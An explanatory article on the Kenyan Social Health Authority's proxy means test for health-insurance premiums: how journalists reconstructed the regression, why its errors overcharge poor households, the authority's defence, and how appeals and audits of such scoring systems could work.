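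The instrument is a proxy means test. Its developers fitted it to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, using one linear regression for towns and another for the countryside. It has 43 variables, such as the sex of the household head, the roof material and whether the family owns a bicycle. The law refers to income, but the model predicts the logarithm of consumption per person. Using the logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit, and means that each trait changes estimated consumption by a percentage instead of a fixed sum.

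Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates the calculation with an invented farming family that earns KSh11,000 a month. Owning a phone adds KSh2,970 to the family's estimated income, electricity adds KSh2,139 and a radio adds KSh1,234. The final estimate is KSh18,500, so the premium is KSh509 a month instead of KSh303.

Some of the amounts look backwards. Mud walls add KSh126 and a concrete floor subtracts KSh2,338. This can happen in a regression because each weight reflects the difference a trait makes after allowing for all the others. Such amounts make the result hard to explain to the family that has to pay.

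### From an information request to a rebuilt model

Two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, worked with The Guardian for more than ten months to test the system. They had to obtain most of what they needed through Kenya's access-to-information law:

1. The government had published a formula in the Gazette before the launch, but it referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators", without listing them.
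2. In August 2025, Africa Uncensored asked SHA for the exact formula, variables and weights.
3. SHA did not respond, so the journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to reply.
4. In November 2025, SHA sent ten pages that named the training survey and gave the formula and the variables, but not the weights.
5. The journalists got the survey data from Kenya's statistics bureau, including some variables that were missing from its public files.
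6. They published their findings on 4 May 2026, 19 months after the system's launch.

Withholding the weights did little to prevent the audit, because a linear regression has only one best set of weights for a given dataset and list of variables, and anyone with both can calculate it. Lighthouse Reports fitted the two regressions to 80% of the surveyed households and tested them on the other 20%. The reconstructed models explained about as much of the variation as a similar model in an academic working paper co-written by at least one of the system's early researchers. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction.

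### How the errors turn a flat rate into a regressive one

The rebuilt model had an R² of 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside, which is normal for a proxy means test. It predicted consumption correctly for 16% of the poorest households and overestimated it for 80%. Among the richest households, it underestimated consumption for more than 60%. (The newspaper People Daily reported the audit as showing that 80% to 90% of all people would be overcharged, but the 80% covers only the poorest.)

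The model missed 39% of households in the poorest two fifths and more than 50% of those in the poorest quarter. Random guessing would miss 60% and 75%, so the model is informative. The formulas that AusAID tested in four other countries did no better than this one.

However, those formulas were meant to choose people for aid, while SHA's model sets a price. Shrinkage toward the mean is harmless when a program pays a fixed number of the poorest, but a premium depends on the predicted amount. If the average prediction follows the straight line derived for wealth maps, with a slope equal to R², a household that consumes a fraction f of the typical amount is charged as if it consumed a fraction f raised to the power R². The table shows the share of its consumption that the household would typically pay, ignoring the KSh300 minimum.

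| Household's true consumption | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical amount | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Half | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Typical | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Double | 1.9% | 2.2% |

So a rate that is flat in law takes a larger share from poorer households in practice.

The model was also more likely to misclassify poor households as non-poor if they had electricity, consisted mostly of women, lived in a richer county, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Each of these traits usually goes with higher consumption, so the model overestimates the consumption of a poor family that has one. In the survey, for example, an elderly farmer in Murang'a County and his wife reported that they sometimes skipped meals. Under the model, they would pay more than 2.5 times what they should, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had a year of vocational training.

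#### What the reconstruction can't settle

Lighthouse Reports did not have SHA's actual model. If SHA cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards, its errors would differ from those in the audit. The journalists also tested their model on survey answers collected by interviewers, whereas real applicants fill in an online form and may make mistakes or hide assets. SHA told them it tries to take some answers from government databases instead.

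Two other points suggest that the 80% overstates how many of the poorest are overcharged. First, the survey contains errors and recorded too little consumption for some of the households that look poorest. The model would seem to overestimate their consumption even if its prediction was right. Second, the KSh300 minimum applies to any household with a predicted income below about KSh10,900 a month. If the model predicts KSh10,000 for a family whose income is KSh6,000, the family's bill stays the same, although it may lose its chance of a full subsidy.

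However, the audit tested the model on households from the same survey used to train it, so the audit could not measure any accuracy the model had lost since 2021.

### The warning before the launch

SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model. In a report completed days before the launch, the consultants called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They found that the survey included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. The survey also predated several economic shocks. They warned that without new training data, the system was highly likely to miscalculate what people should pay.

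The age of the data could have raised or lowered premiums. Families that had become poorer since the survey but still had the same house and possessions would be overcharged. But unless SHA adjusts the predictions for inflation, they are in 2021 shillings, which tends to lower premiums relative to current household consumption.

Because no newer national survey was available, IDinsight proposed changing the method. One model would first sort households into low, middle and high income, and a second would place each household in a narrower income band within its group. Fixed rules would then override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would go into the KSh5,000 to KSh10,000 band. IDinsight estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but did not guarantee an overall improvement.

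Lighthouse Reports tested both versions and found that the original regression put 54% of low-income households in the correct band, while the proposed replacement put only 47% there. This test used the 2021 survey, which IDinsight had criticized as outdated, and the consultants had collected some data of their own, so the replacement might do better with current households than it did in the audit. But neither test gives a good reason to expect it to fix the problem.

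It is also unclear whether SHA adopted the changes. IDinsight delivered the code by the end of September 2024, but when SHA replied to the journalists in November 2025, it described the original model. In May 2026 SHA said it had used outside experts' advice to improve the tool, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026).

#### Choosing which mistake to make

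David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government knowingly accepted overcharging more poor households to try to assess rich ones correctly. The alternative was to try to assess poor households correctly and undercharge more rich ones. Khaoya argued that a rich household that pays too little will never report the mistake, while a poor household that pays too much can appeal.

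This makes appeals essential to the system, not just a safeguard for rare cases. SHA had 12.6 million registered members from the informal sector in March 2026. If they resembled the surveyed households, about 2 million would belong to the poorest two fifths but have predicted incomes above that level.

The government also has a financial motive to raise the predictions, because higher predicted incomes mean higher premiums. It would have no such motive if the model allocated a fixed aid budget. One engineer who helped build the model told the journalists that officials had asked whether it could be made to bring in more money. That is a single anonymous account, and the audit found no evidence that anyone had raised the predictions to increase revenue.

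### The authority's defense

SHA responded on 6 May 2026. It argued that the old fund had been far more unfair, because an informal worker earning KSh10,000 a month paid KSh500, or 5% of their income, while someone earning KSh1 million paid KSh1,700, or 0.17%. It also said that other countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, use proxy means tests.

SHA's main evidence was the distribution of premiums, which Bosire reported in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. SHA assesses 92% of informal households at KSh850 a month or less, with 45% at KSh300 to KSh500 and 47% at KSh501 to KSh850. Only 0.4% have to pay more than KSh3,500.

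These figures show that most bills are small compared with those of the few richest households, but the bills may still be wrong. A premium of KSh850 implies an income of almost KSh31,000 a month. The official poverty line in 2021 was KSh7,193 per adult a month in towns and KSh3,947 in the countryside. At the same rate, three adults at the poverty line should pay KSh593 in a town and KSh326 in a village. Many poor households could be paying too much even in SHA's two lowest bands.

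The same figures weaken SHA's comparison with the old fund. More than half of the assessed households owe more than the former flat fee of KSh500. Africa Uncensored's hypothetical family, which earns little more than the worker in SHA's example, would pay a premium of KSh509, slightly more than before.

Some of the criticism also overstates the burden. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers are charged KSh650 a month, which the article puts at 10% or more of income for those below the poverty line. That is about right for an adult living alone, but for a household of three adults at the urban poverty line, KSh650 would be 3% of income, slightly above the legal rate. Even a correctly calculated premium, however, can be unaffordable for a family that is short of food.

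### What else could the government use?

Kenya's earlier attempts to identify poor families suggest that dropping the formula would not solve the problem. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim et al., 2026) examines these attempts. A ministry identified the beneficiaries of a health insurance subsidy program launched in 2014, and about 65% of them came from the wealthiest groups. Counties selected the beneficiaries of a later program, which ran from 2020 to 2022. They used different methods, relied on poorly funded health volunteers, and left out some poor families.

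The evidence from Bangladesh also favours a proxy means test over community meetings, at least for finding the households that consume least. Lighthouse Reports did not compare SHA's model with any alternative or say which would work better. But even the best available method for choosing whom to help can be a poor way to set individual prices.

Maritim and colleagues interviewed officials, aid donors, health workers and others, who worried that SHA's test would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and ignore local ideas of poverty. According to one of Africa Uncensored's sources, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also cautioned that the model would handle informal workers' irregular earnings poorly.

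Even with the same model, SHA could reduce the harm by charging the minimum premium to the 40% of households with the lowest predicted incomes. Shrinkage would then no longer raise their bills. Poor families that the model ranked too high would still pay too much, and SHA would collect less money from the families it moved to the minimum.

### After the investigation

The means test was still in use in late November 2026, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). SHA had said in May that it would keep refining the test as it collected more household data.

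In July, President William Ruto announced plans to abandon means-tested university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that Senator Boni Khalwale then urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund.

Ruto told parliament on 18 November that 33.7 million Kenyans were registered with SHA, compared with about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. But Africa Check found that the old fund had about 15.5 million members and 14.5 million dependants. Registration also does not mean a person's insurance is active. In March 2026, SHA had 16.8 million principal members but only 4.78 million active contributors.

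Employers deduct premiums from salaries, so most of the 4.2 million salaried members were probably among those contributors. If all of them were, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were paying, or roughly one in 20. Wrong premiums could be part of the reason so few paid, but a correct premium may also be too high for many families, and some people may not want to pay until they are ill. SHA has introduced a plan that lets informal workers pay in instalments.

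### What a household can do

A family that disagrees with its premium can ask SHA for a review. In May 2026, SHA promised to simplify and speed up reviews and to add other ways of settling disputes. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, told reporters that she had struggled to pay while pregnant and had appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

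The legal right to an appeal is less clear. The regulation on means testing lets SHA reassess households from time to time but does not give them the right to demand a reassessment. The 2023 law that created SHA also established a Dispute Resolution Tribunal, which has had procedural rules since March 2024. Households could also go to court, but a lawsuit is hardly practical over a few hundred shillings a month. The Court of Appeal let the new system go ahead while it considered a case about the law's validity, according to Oraro's *Highlights of The Social Health Insurance (Amendment) Regulations, 2024*.

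An appeal that only corrects the answers on the form would miss most of the errors that the audit found. The farmer in Murang'a did have a radio and a covered toilet, and the prediction could be 2.5 times too high even if every answer was right. To fix such a case, officials would need the authority to overrule the model based on other evidence, such as a short interview about what the family eats and earns.

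Publishing the weights would help families see which answers had raised their premiums, but it would also show them which answers to falsify. Participants in the Kenyan phone experiment similarly changed their behavior once they knew the rule. Outside auditors could check the model without public weights if they had the training data and the list of variables.

### Checking a score made from images

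Lighthouse Reports notes that governments also use algorithms to decide who receives cash transfers in Jordan and which elderly people get a pension in Peru. When a score comes from satellite images, people have no form to correct, and an audit like the one in Kenya would be harder to carry out. Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce different weights, so a reconstructed model might not make the same mistakes as the original. The public survey coordinates are also displaced, while a government may have trained its model on the true ones.

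Auditors would therefore need either the model or its score for every place. They could then survey a random sample of places and compare the results with the scores. They should report the average error separately for poor, middling and rich places, and for groups such as poor districts with electricity. A new survey would also show whether the model had become less accurate over time, which the Kenyan audit could not do. Publishing phone-based scores for individuals would expose who is poor, but an agency could let an auditor compare the scores with survey answers from people who consent.

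If a map ranks a village as richer than it is, the residents could appeal together, and the agency could interview a sample of households there. The agency would have to judge the appeal on those interviews, because checking the image again would only confirm that the roofs are metal.

Appeals can't replace random surveys, however. As Khaoya pointed out, people who benefit from a mistake do not report it, so appeals reveal only the errors that hurt people. Appeals also miss people who don't know a score exists. In Kenya each household at least sees its premium, but a family in a village that a satellite program skips may never learn that the village was considered.

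The timing of the checks also matters. IDinsight gave its assessment within days of a national launch, when the government could only make small changes or postpone the whole program. A government could instead test a model in a few districts first and decide beforehand how large an error among the poorest would stop the launch.
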